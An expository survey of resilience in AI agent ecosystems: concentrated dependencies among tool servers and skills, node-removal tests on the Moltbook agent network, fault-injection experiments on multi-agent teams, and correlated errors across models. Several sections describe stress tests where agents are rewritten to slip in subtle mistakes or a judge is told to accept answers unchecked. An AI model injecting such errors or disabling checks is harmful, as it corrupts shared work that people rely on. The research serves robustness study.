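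Unmaintained projects make shared code more dangerous, because nobody installs the corrected version when a library has a flaw. Guo and colleagues report that developers had updated 40.9% of the servers in the previous 90 days, and that 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. The second figure is hard to believe, because their own filter was supposed to exclude projects with no changes for 12 months. MCP itself was also less than a year old when they collected the data, so no MCP server could have been inactive for that long. Either many of the listings were not MCP servers or something went wrong with the measurement.

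Censys instead found shared code by comparing the tools that services offered. Of the 12,520 services, 42.6% offered exactly the same set as at least one other service, which suggests that many were copies of the same program. One family of 319 services, each named after a different local area, had identical tools.

The largest study of shared parts concerns skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program that reads a skill and identifies what it depends on, then ran it on 1.43 million skills. Of these, 8.92% depended on other skills, 15.48% on software packages and 22.25% on outside services. These shares add up to less than half, so most skills had no dependency that the program could detect. Jia and colleagues found that the dependencies that did exist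 were highly concentrated on a small set of skills and packages.

Someone who inspects only the skill they are about to install won't see many of these links. For example, 98% of the dependencies on axios were indirect, through something else the skill relied on. An engineer who maps only direct dependencies could therefore miss a hub.

A dependency of this kind also behaves differently from a link to a running service. Jia and colleagues cite users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who report that the system distributes skills as copied snapshots. If the author deletes the original, the copies keep working, so removing even a very popular skill does little immediate harm. But a copy made from a faulty original keeps the fault, and the author's correction may never reach it. The classic experiment of deleting nodes captures the effect of removing a skill, but not the persistence of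 faults in its copies.

### Which servers people actually use

A registry lists an unused server in the same way as one with a million users, so hosting figures can miss hubs or show hubs where a failure would do little harm.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates use from downloads and covers 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Official servers, published by registered companies such as PayPal, Google and GitHub, provide about 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads (58%). Use is therefore much more concentrated than supply, but this total doesn't show whether one official server dominates or many share the downloads.

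Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and cautions that a download records an installation, which may be followed by thousands of uses or none. The count leaves out remote servers, which need no download, and copies that companies keep on their own systems. Stein suggests that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

A heavily downloaded server is also a different kind of hub from a heavily used remote one, because each download is a separate copy on a separate machine. If Microsoft's computers went offline for a day, existing copies of its server for controlling a web browser would keep running. The copies do share a source of new versions, which is much like the registry in the support desk.

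In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) come closest to building a true dependency graph. They searched public code for configuration files that list the tool servers an agent should connect to, and found 9,200 server entries. They matched 5,975 of these to known servers, giving 5,138 distinct links between projects and servers.

Tounoussi and colleagues don't report how many links each server has, but their totals show that most have none. The data set contains 78,302 candidate servers, and 5,138 links can reach at most 5,138 of them, so at least 93% appear in no matched configuration. Because the data are public, anyone could count the links to each server to get the in-degrees and use them to calculate kappa.

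The result would still need to be treated with caution, because about a third of the entries match no known server and nobody has yet checked how accurate the matches are. The links come from public code, which may be quite different from what companies run internally. An entry in a configuration file also shows only that someone intended to use a server.

Guo and colleagues also examined 341 clients, the programs that connect agents to tool servers, and found that 81% supported a connection to only one server. Such a client loses all its tools when that server fails, even if the server makes up only a small share of the ecosystem.

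### Model providers and agent frameworks

In most deployments that don't run their own model, every agent probably needs a model provider, as in the support desk. Model providers are therefore likely to be among the largest hubs in the ecosystem, but none of these studies counts how many agents depend on each provider.

The nearest thing is a by-product of Stein's work, which searched the history of each tool server's code for traces of AI coding agents. It found them in the first month of work on 5,494 servers. Of these servers, 68.6% had traces of Claude, 9.2% of Cursor, 9.1% of GitHub's Copilot and 6.0% of OpenAI's Codex. These shares give an index of about 0.49, far higher than any in the larger hosting samples.

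That number is an imperfect measure of dependence on providers. Stein could count only agents that leave a clear label, so the count favours products that sign their work. Cursor and Copilot also let users choose among models from several companies, so a coding product's share isn't the share of any one model provider. A more basic problem is that a server Claude helped to write doesn't need Claude in order to run, so it would keep working if Anthropic's service stopped. Such servers may tend to contain the same mistakes, but these studies haven't measured how strong that tendency is.

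The evidence on agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, is even weaker. The most common server name in the Censys scan was that of one such framework, LangGraph, with 362 services, or 2.9% of the total. That figure includes only systems that were visible on the open internet and used the default name, so it isn't an estimate of LangGraph's share of agents.

Stein argues that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in a widely used model would reach every agent built on it. Stein also notes that some regulators already track how far critical organisations depend on a small number of models. The argument is sound even without precise market shares. But a company that wants to know how large the provider hub is for its own agents has to count for itself how many of them rely on each provider.

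### Agents that talk to each other

The best public evidence on messages between agents comes from Moltbook, a site opened in January 2026 where agents publish posts and comment on each other's. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) covers 235,572 posts and 1,540,238 comments by 39,924 agents. In its network, an arrow runs from each commenter to the agent that wrote the post. An agent's in-degree is therefore the number of different agents that commented on its posts, and its out-degree is the number of different agents whose posts it commented on.

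Attention was very uneven, with a median in-degree of 6, a mean of 14.4 and a maximum of 1,031. Commenting was even more uneven. The median agent wrote one comment, while one account wrote 120,969, or 8% of the total. Sodano and colleagues' published percentiles imply that the busiest 1% of accounts, about 400 agents, wrote more than half of all comments.

The network also has a small, dense core. Sodano and colleagues found it by repeatedly removing agents with fewer than a chosen number of links, and raising that number until any further increase would have removed every agent. This left 343 agents (0.9% of the network), each linked to at least 102 others in the group. The rest of the network fits a core-periphery pattern less well. The usual measure of fit is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, and here it was about 0.11.

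A power law describes the in-degrees poorly, as it does in other networks with hubs. Sodano and colleagues fitted one with an exponent of about 1.5, and the fitted curve differs from the data by as much as 19 percentage points. A power law with that exponent would give hundreds of agents an in-degree above 1,031, but no agent had one that high. They conclude that the network isn't strictly scale-free, though this matters little for its robustness.

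### Removing agents from Moltbook

Sodano and colleagues then repeated the classic experiment. They removed agents at random, in order of in-degree, or in order of out-degree, and measured the giant component as a share of its original size. Removing 20% of the agents leaves at most 80%, so the second column of the table gives the ceiling for each row.

| Agents removed | Most that could remain | Random removal | Highest in-degree first | Highest out-degree first |
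|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Random removal does almost no damage beyond the loss of the removed agents. After 20% of the agents are removed at random, nearly 98% of the rest are still connected. That figure falls to 19% when the agents with the highest out-degree are removed first. The value for 10% random removal looks slightly too low, since it implies that only 96% of the remaining agents were connected at that point.

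In the first row, removing the 1% of agents that commented on the most authors disconnects another 24% of the network, or more than 9,000 agents. Removing the 1% whose posts attracted the most commenters disconnects about 1%. At least a quarter of the accounts never wrote a comment, so their only links came from comments by others. Such an account is cut off if the only agent that ever replied to it was one of the mass commenters removed.

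Sodano and colleagues interpret this to mean that active agents hold the network together. Another reading is that thousands of nearly silent accounts were barely part of the network, linked to it by only a comment or two each from a few very busy accounts. Repeating the removal test without weak links could help distinguish the two readings. Sodano and colleagues already leave out weak links in their picture of the network, which shows only links with at least five comments. If the test had a much smaller effect on that reduced network, the second reading would be better.

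Moltbook is more fragile under targeted attack than under random loss, but it is sturdier than the Internet and Web maps tested in the experiments of 2000, partly because it has more links per node. The Internet map broke up after an attack on 3% of its nodes, and the Web map after an attack on 6.7%. In Moltbook, 15% of the network still forms one connected piece after the most damaging attack in the table has removed almost 8,000 agents.

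On the other hand, a better attack probably exists. The removal test counted two agents as connected if either had commented on the other. The natural target in such a network is the agent with the most neighbours, counting both those it commented on and those that commented on it. Ranking by in-degree or out-degree alone misses some of these agents.

If the direction of links is ignored, 99.9% of the agents belong to a single component. If paths have to follow the arrows, only 33.5% can all reach one another. The first figure is more useful for studying how text spreads, because text can pass both ways along one arrow: an agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, and the author may then read the comment. The second is more useful for studying chains of requests and replies that need both sides to respond.

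### How far Moltbook can stand in for other systems

Other studies of Moltbook also find hubs but disagree about much of the rest of the network's structure. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, the top 1% of agents account for 29% of engagement and 46% of betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other agents run through a given agent. Nearly every agent belongs to the giant component, and two agents linked to the same third agent are often linked to each other. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) instead reports little clustering, long paths and several isolated groups, and describes communication as "largely decentralized" despite the hubs. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) describes a few central agents that repeatedly engage with agents at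 the edge of the network.

The studies most likely disagree because they define a link differently. Counting two agents as linked whenever they take part in the same discussion makes every discussion a tight cluster, and most of those clusters disappear if a link requires a direct reply. Hubs seem to appear under either definition. Sodano and colleagues also cite early studies, including those by Holtz and by De Marzo and Garcia, as evidence of very uneven activity and a few central agents. No second data set supports the results of the removal experiment.

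The fragility and the tiny core may also be products of the site's first weeks. Francesco Bertolotti, who worked on the removal study, said in AIhub's *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (2026) that the group needs a longer record to find out whether they last.

The most serious limit is that a link on Moltbook records only that one agent once commented on another's post. If the commenter disappears, the other agent doesn't stop, lose a tool or wait for an answer, so the table shows how a conversation would break up, not how much work would be lost. In the support desk, a worker without its orchestrator has nothing to do. Moltbook's hubs also arose because some agents happened to comment far more than others, whereas an engineer makes an orchestrator a hub on purpose and can add a second one.

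Moltbook is therefore a better guide to open systems, where agents from many owners approach each other freely, than to teams with assigned roles. Even for open systems, its message graph of 39,924 nodes omits Moltbook's own servers, which carry every post and comment. If those servers stop, every conversation on the site stops, including those among the 343 agents in the core.

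## How well do teams of agents cope with random faults?

Deleting agents from Moltbook shows how a conversation breaks up. To measure how much work a team loses, researchers give a small team tasks with known answers, introduce a fault, and count how many tasks the team still gets right. These teams often cope with a faulty worker if another agent can catch the mistake or has a second source of information. They do much worse when the fault affects the checker or the instructions that all the agents work from.

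### One bad worker

An early result, first released in 2024, suggested that hierarchies cope better with faults. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six existing systems of two to five agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 trick arithmetic questions, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare.

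They sorted the systems into three structures. In a linear team, work passes one way from agent to agent. In a flat team, the agents talk back and forth as equals. A hierarchical team has an agent above the others, such as a judge who hears two debaters and decides between them.

Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty at a time and didn't tell the others. In one method, they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it slipped in mistakes the others were unlikely to notice. In the other, they left the agent unchanged and used a language model to corrupt its messages, by default a fifth of the lines in every message. Performance fell by 5.5% on average in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The researchers think hierarchies did best because the agent at the top sees several versions of an answer, so it is more likely to notice that one is wrong.

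But in the main comparison, the faulty agent was always one that did the work itself, such as a coder or a debater, and never the leader, such as the final judge or critic. The result is good evidence that a working leader can compensate for a faulty worker, but the comparison didn't test a faulty leader.

A smaller test did put faults in agents that hand out work, though neither of its two teams was hierarchical. MetaGPT, a linear team of five agents, solved 22.0% of the programming problems when its product manager was faulty and 26.8% when its coder was. Camel, a flat team of two, solved 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. As expected, both teams did worse when the faulty agent was the one handing out work, but the gaps are only seven or eight problems out of 164 and could be due to chance.

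The sizes of the three drops are also questionable. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which can't average 5.5%. In addition, one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only the programming task, where faults reduced performance most (22.6%), while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

Some injected errors improved the results. In one case, Camel's second agent noticed an obvious planted bug and asked for a correction, and the coder then fixed an older bug as well. Subtler errors did more harm. In all six systems, a code comment claiming that a bug had been corrected could get faulty code accepted.

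### A second route for the evidence

A much larger experiment reversed the ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran small teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They used three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen. They lost, delayed or damaged messages between the agents but left the agents themselves alone. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, against 3.3% for sequential (linear) teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

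Most of the contradiction comes from the labels. The hierarchical team in this experiment is a supervisor with a single worker, so if the worker's report is lost, the supervisor has no other source of information. The flat team is a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker, with an added link that sends the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. When the worker's report to the verifier was lost, the success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher with this link than without it. When a message was lost earlier, before the worker had any evidence to send, the flat team's advantage was below 0.7 points.

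Five of the six types of fault in the main test hit the handover that the extra line bypasses, so the 53.0% figure depends heavily on where the experimenters put the faults. In the debates that Huang and colleagues tested, the judge heard from two debaters. In both experiments, the teams that coped best gave the deciding agent a second source that the fault hadn't touched. The labels "flat" and "hierarchical" are a poor guide to whether a team has such a source.

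The extra line helped less with errors that gave no warning. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the team carried on as normal and ended with a wrong result. Of the failures caused by a report with parts missing, 76.2% were silent, compared with none of those caused by a lost report. Silent failures made up about half of the remaining failures in the flat teams, but less than a fifth in the other two structures. A team that copes well with crashes may therefore still be bad at noticing wrong output.

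### Fifteen kinds of fault

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng et al., 2026) tested a wider range of faults on three teams, each with its own task. MetaGPT, a pipeline, wrote code for the 164 programming problems. Table-Critic answered 400 questions about tables, using a judge that checks each answer and sends bad ones back for revision. Camel attempted 251 shopping tasks on a simulated website. Each team ran once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3. Without faults, DeepSeek-V3 did worse on all three tasks.

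Eight of the 15 fault types affect a single agent:

- a plan that can't be carried out
- a plan with essential details missing
- lost memory
- a conversation history cut too short
- an invented fact
- the wrong tool
- a wrong value sent to a tool
- a badly formatted tool call

The other seven affect how the team works together. An agent can have two conflicting roles, or an instruction to trust another agent blindly. The user's request can be contradictory or vague. Messages can loop back to their sender, arrive many times, or go to agents that don't need them. The experimenters produced all these faults by editing the agents' instructions, rewriting their output in transit, or rerouting messages.

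The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the team still solves with one. The ranges below cover the two models.

| Fault | MetaGPT (pipeline) | Table-Critic (judge and revision) |
|---|---|---|
| Looping, repeated or misdirected messages | above 93% | not applicable |
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | above 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague request | at most 14% | 17–41% |
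| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |

MetaGPT handled the message faults easily because ordinary program code filters out duplicate and irrelevant messages before an agent sees them. It did badly with faulty plans because each stage builds on the one before. Table-Critic's judge gave that team a chance to recover, but the two teams did different tasks, so the judge may not explain the whole gap between them. Checking helped much less when the user's request was faulty, presumably because the judge had the same bad request as the other agents.

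The last row comes closest to testing a failed leader. In Table-Critic, the experimenters told the judge to accept every answer without checking, then put errors into the answers. The team kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. One careless line in the judge's instructions was enough to remove nearly all the protection on the stronger model, and an attacker who controlled the judge could do more than switch off its checks.

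A stronger model did help with some other faults. When the experimenters planted invented facts, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes on GPT-5 and 23% on DeepSeek-V3. But in *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27%. Stronger models also seem to help little with faulty tool servers. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) states its conclusion in its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", and modelled its faults on 57,240 problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects.

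### Random errors and a vote

In these experiments, the researchers chose where the fault would occur. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to random failure in the network sense. It used larger teams of 10, 15 or 20 agents, all running Qwen2.5-32B. Each agent answers a question, sees the answers of the agents linked to it, and revises its own. After three rounds, the team chooses its answer by majority vote. In every round, each agent has the same probability *p* of giving a random answer, regardless of its position in the network.

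If F(*p*) is the team's accuracy at error rate *p*, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

or its average accuracy over all error rates, as a share of its accuracy with no errors. The experimenters estimated this from six values of *p*. On that estimate, a team that kept its full accuracy until every answer was random would score about 0.9.

On hard mathematics problems, the best designs scored 0.81 with 10 agents and 10 links, and 0.85 with 20 agents and 60 links. Scores on general-knowledge questions and chess moves also tended to rise with more agents and links. These scores are impressive given that, averaged over the range, half the answers are random. But random answers are easy to outvote because they rarely agree with one another, so a few matching correct answers can win. Real mistakes can be much more alike, especially when the agents share a model.

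The experiment also offers some evidence against hubs. For 10 agents and 10 links, the *ResMAS* method gave every agent the same number of links and scored 0.813 on mathematics. A rival method linked several agents to one hub, left others isolated, and scored 0.490. But the two teams had different instructions, and only the *ResMAS* agents were warned about misleading answers. Another rival method used a random network with improved instructions and scored 0.785, so the instructions probably explain most of the gap. In a separate comparison with identical instructions, *ResMAS* found a hierarchical layout more resilient than a centralised one.

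None of these agents had to count the votes. The software did that, and it never made a mistake.

### When the orchestrator makes mistakes too

Suppose five workers answer the same question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. An orchestrator takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if at least three workers are wrong, which happens with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

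The vote has cut the error rate by more than two-thirds. Now suppose the orchestrator spoils 5% of results, perhaps by miscounting or by garbling the final answer. The result is right only if both the majority and the orchestrator are right, so the total error rate is

1 − (1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 10.5%.

Extra workers reduce only the first source of error:

| Workers | Wrong majority | Wrong final result |
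|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The final error rate can't fall below the orchestrator's 5%, however many workers vote. Going from 9 workers to 21 more than doubles the cost of the workers and lowers the final error rate by less than two percentage points. Halving the orchestrator's error rate would lower the final rate by more.

Voting also requires several agents to do the same job, whereas many teams split a job into different parts. The orchestrator then has to find errors by checking. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this case by assuming that workers err independently, that the orchestrator catches a fixed share of errors, and that one uncaught error spoils the whole result. With *n* workers, an error rate of *p* and a detection rate of *d*, the team fails with probability

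1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

A team of five workers, each with a 20% error rate, would fail 67% of the time with no checking. If the orchestrator caught three-quarters of the errors, the team would fail 23% of the time, still slightly more often than the 20% for a single worker doing one part. The model leaves out any errors the orchestrator adds.

### How much do errors grow in practice?

Agents make many mistakes even when experimenters don't introduce faults. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. The main comparison used up to four agents, and a further test used up to nine.

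The study compared four team structures. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that checked the workers' output. Agents in decentralised teams debated with one another, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures create. A single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of actual failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Average failure rates were 63.0% for independent teams and 53.7% for centralised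 ones. In their statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

The breakdown by error type is better evidence for central checking. Single agents failed to use earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams and 24.1% for independent ones. Contradictions were also rarer in teams with an orchestrator.

Checking took extra turns, though. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, against 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues gave every set-up the same total budget of text, so messages between agents left less room for working on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a Minecraft crafting game, where each step depends on the last, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Overall,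 across the six sets of tasks, centralised teams did no better than single agents.

In one test, the workers' quality mattered more than the orchestrator's. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in the same team on a web research task. In all three companies' model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This result may not apply to orchestrator faults, because a weak orchestrator can still pass on good work, while one that has crashed or misreads every request can't.

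### From twenty agents to thousands

The largest team in any of these experiments had 20 agents, and most teams had fewer than ten. A team of hundreds or thousands could cope with random faults better or worse than these small teams did.

Kim and colleagues argue that teams hit a hard limit beyond three or four agents, because the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. That limit depends on their fixed budget, and a company that adds agents usually pays for more computing too. The team Martin describes finished its proof with 1,000 agents.

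Checking, however, could get much harder. In the model above, when five workers each have a 20% error rate, the orchestrator must catch 90% of errors to keep the whole job's failure rate at 10%. With 100 workers, it would have to catch 99.5% while reading 20 times as much output. This applies only when every part must be right. At the support desk, each request is a separate job, so an uncaught mistake usually harms only one customer.

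The experiments also provide little evidence of how often random faults would bring down a large team. None of them selects the failing agent at random from a team that includes its orchestrator, so they mostly leave out the rare random loss of the orchestrator, which accounts for half of the expected damage at the support desk.

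## Can an accident at a shared service do as much harm as an attack?

An accident at a shared service can do as much harm as an attack, if harm means lost work. When the support desk's model provider goes down, all 101 agents stop, whether a technician's mistake or a planned attack caused the outage. An attacker who controls a service can also do other kinds of harm.

The classic theory can underestimate how often such accidents happen, because it assumes that nodes fail independently and with equal probability, and that losing one node leaves the others working. Shared services break these assumptions in at least three ways: a failure can overload the remaining nodes, two systems can depend on each other, and copies of a service can contain the same fault.

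### Load that moves to the survivors

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, added load to the experiment of removing nodes. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's normal load *L* is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L.

With α = 0.2, for example, each node can carry 20% more than its normal load. The simulation removes one node, and traffic shifts to the new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too. Rerouting and failures continue until no node is overloaded.

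In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, removing the single busiest node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest component shrank by more than 20%. Removing one random node did little damage on average, because most nodes carry little traffic. The contrast between random failure and targeted attack is therefore sharper in this model, since an attacker needs to remove only one node instead of several percent of them. Networks in which every node had three links had no cascade after either kind of removal, even with only 5% spare capacity.

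The most dangerous node to lose is the one carrying the most load, which may not have the most links. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, losing one high-load node left less than half the network connected, even with capacity doubled. Removing well-connected nodes or random ones did not start a large cascade. Doyle and colleagues made a similar point about Internet routers.

A service that runs as several equal copies behaves differently, because the load of a lost copy moves to all the others. If *m* of *n* copies fail, the load on each survivor rises by a factor of *n*/(*n* − *m*). Suppose the support desk's ticket server runs as ten copies, each able to carry 20% more than its normal load. After one crash, the other nine each carry 11% more and keep running. After a second, the remaining eight would each have to carry 25% more, so they all fail. None of the copies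 is a hub, so two random crashes do as much damage as an attacker who chooses which two to disable.

Concentrating the losses can even reduce the damage. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) applied Motter and Lai's model to the loss of many nodes at once in random networks without large hubs. Attacks on one part of the network were less destructive than attacks on nodes chosen at random.

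Programs usually retry failed requests, which adds load that the model leaves out. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested programs that switch to a backup model provider when the main one fails. In one test, the switch overwhelmed the backup and locked it out permanently. To show why, the paper describes 100 requests that all move at once to a backup that accepts 15 a minute. If each refused request is retried after exactly two seconds, the backup receives up to 3,000 attempts a minute, 200 times its limit. Randomizing the waiting times lets the backup recover, but at 15 a minute the 100 requests still take nearly seven minutes to clear.

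Overload can also outlast its cause. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a server whose queue fills to about 100 requests during a brief spike. The queue stays full because clients keep repeating requests that have timed out, and the failure rate remains high for more than 600 seconds after the spike ends.

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes a version of this problem that is specific to agents. A server that runs a language model can save its work on the earlier part of a conversation, so the next request takes less computation. During a surge, there isn't enough space to hold the saved work for every conversation, and the server has to redo some of it. Each agent's session then takes longer, so more sessions are open at once and the shortage of space gets worse. Pausing existing sessions ended the slowdown far more reliably than turning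 away new ones. The paper also cites another team's test, in which a ten-minute surge cut the server's useful output by about 88% in the period that followed.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) studies pairs of networks in which each node depends on a node in the other network. In one example, the power stations in a grid need instructions from the computers that control them, and the computers need electricity from the stations.

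Their model pairs every node in network A with a random node in network B. Some nodes in A then fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them. This breaks both networks into pieces, and only nodes in each network's giant component, its largest connected piece, keep working. When a node in A is cut off from A's giant component, its partner in B stops too. That breaks B into more pieces, which disables more nodes in A, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

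A single network with randomly placed links needs an average of more than one link per node to have a giant component. A coupled pair of such networks needs about 2.46 (the paper's abstract gives 2.445, but its equations give 2.455). With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps its giant component until 75% of its nodes have failed at random, while a coupled pair collapses at about 39%.

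The collapse is also much more sudden. The table shows results from Buldyrev and colleagues' equations for very large networks that average four links per node.

| Nodes removed at random | Nodes still working, single network | Nodes still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | None |

After the pair lost 30% of its nodes, an operator would see a degraded but working system and have little warning that losing another 10% would destroy it.

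Hubs make coupled networks more vulnerable to random failure, the reverse of the classic result for single networks. When Buldyrev and colleagues compared coupled networks with the same average degree, those with more unequal degrees collapsed after smaller random losses. One reason is that a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so the hub fails as soon as that node is cut off. The other reason is that if the average stays at four and a few nodes have a great many links, more of the rest must have very few, and these are easily cut off.

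This finding is about which networks cope best with accidents, and Buldyrev and colleagues didn't compare random failures with attacks on hubs. Their model also requires dependence in both directions, which the support desk mostly lacks. The agents depend on the model provider, but the provider doesn't depend on them, so a failure at the provider spreads to the agents and stops there.

If the company used agents to restart its crashed machines and ran those agents on the same machines, a crash could disable the agents needed to repair it. An engineer can often remove this kind of loop, for instance by running the repair agents somewhere else. An engineer can also avoid random pairing, and making each hub depend on a well-connected partner should remove some of the extra fragility.

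### Copies that contain the same fault

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Safety engineers often describe them with a single number, β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each of *n* copies fails with probability *p*, and a common cause disables all of them, the probability that every copy fails is roughly

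βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Adding copies quickly shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, three copies would all be down 0.0001% of the time. With β at 10%, they are all down about 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often, and increasing the number of copies to a hundred would leave that figure almost unchanged.

β is easy to underestimate from an incident log. Suppose that 99 of every 100 incidents at the support desk stop one random agent, and the other is a faulty model update that stops all 101. The update is only 1% of incidents, but in each incident a given agent has about a 0.98% chance (0.99/101) of failing on its own and a 1% chance of being stopped by the update. About half of that agent's failures therefore come from the update, so β is about 50%.

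Agents that run on the same model share its mistakes as well as its outages. Using models from different companies does not fully solve this, because different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

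Using models from a second company reduced shared errors only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger collection and 2.2 points in the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

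Later studies found the same problem on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The paper puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research and because a surprising event gives all forecasters similar errors, whether or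 not they think alike.

These figures do not estimate β, because the two multiple-choice studies count only questions that models got wrong. They measure how similar the errors are, not how often one model's failure coincides with another's. The most direct evidence of how often failures coincide comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), in which AI coding agents wrote programs to the same specification, a set of rules for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 48 programs that passed a first check then ran on the same million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

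Redundancy still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input per million on average. Because they shared errors, voting reduced failures by about two-thirds instead of more than 99%.

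Operators can choose models that fail together less often. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers to ordinary prompts. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than apart, they share a lot of structure. The measure also corrects for the length of the answers and the characters they use. When the most diverse groups of five models voted on benchmark questions, they gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100, against 12.7 for groups of equally able models. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer errors.

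A reduction of one wrong answer in ten is useful but small. Tieman and Markou think it is small partly because the available models, which came from 20 providers, differ so little. They also tested only question answering. Agents that exchange messages can also converge on a mistake by changing their answers to match what the others seem to believe, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls conformity bias.

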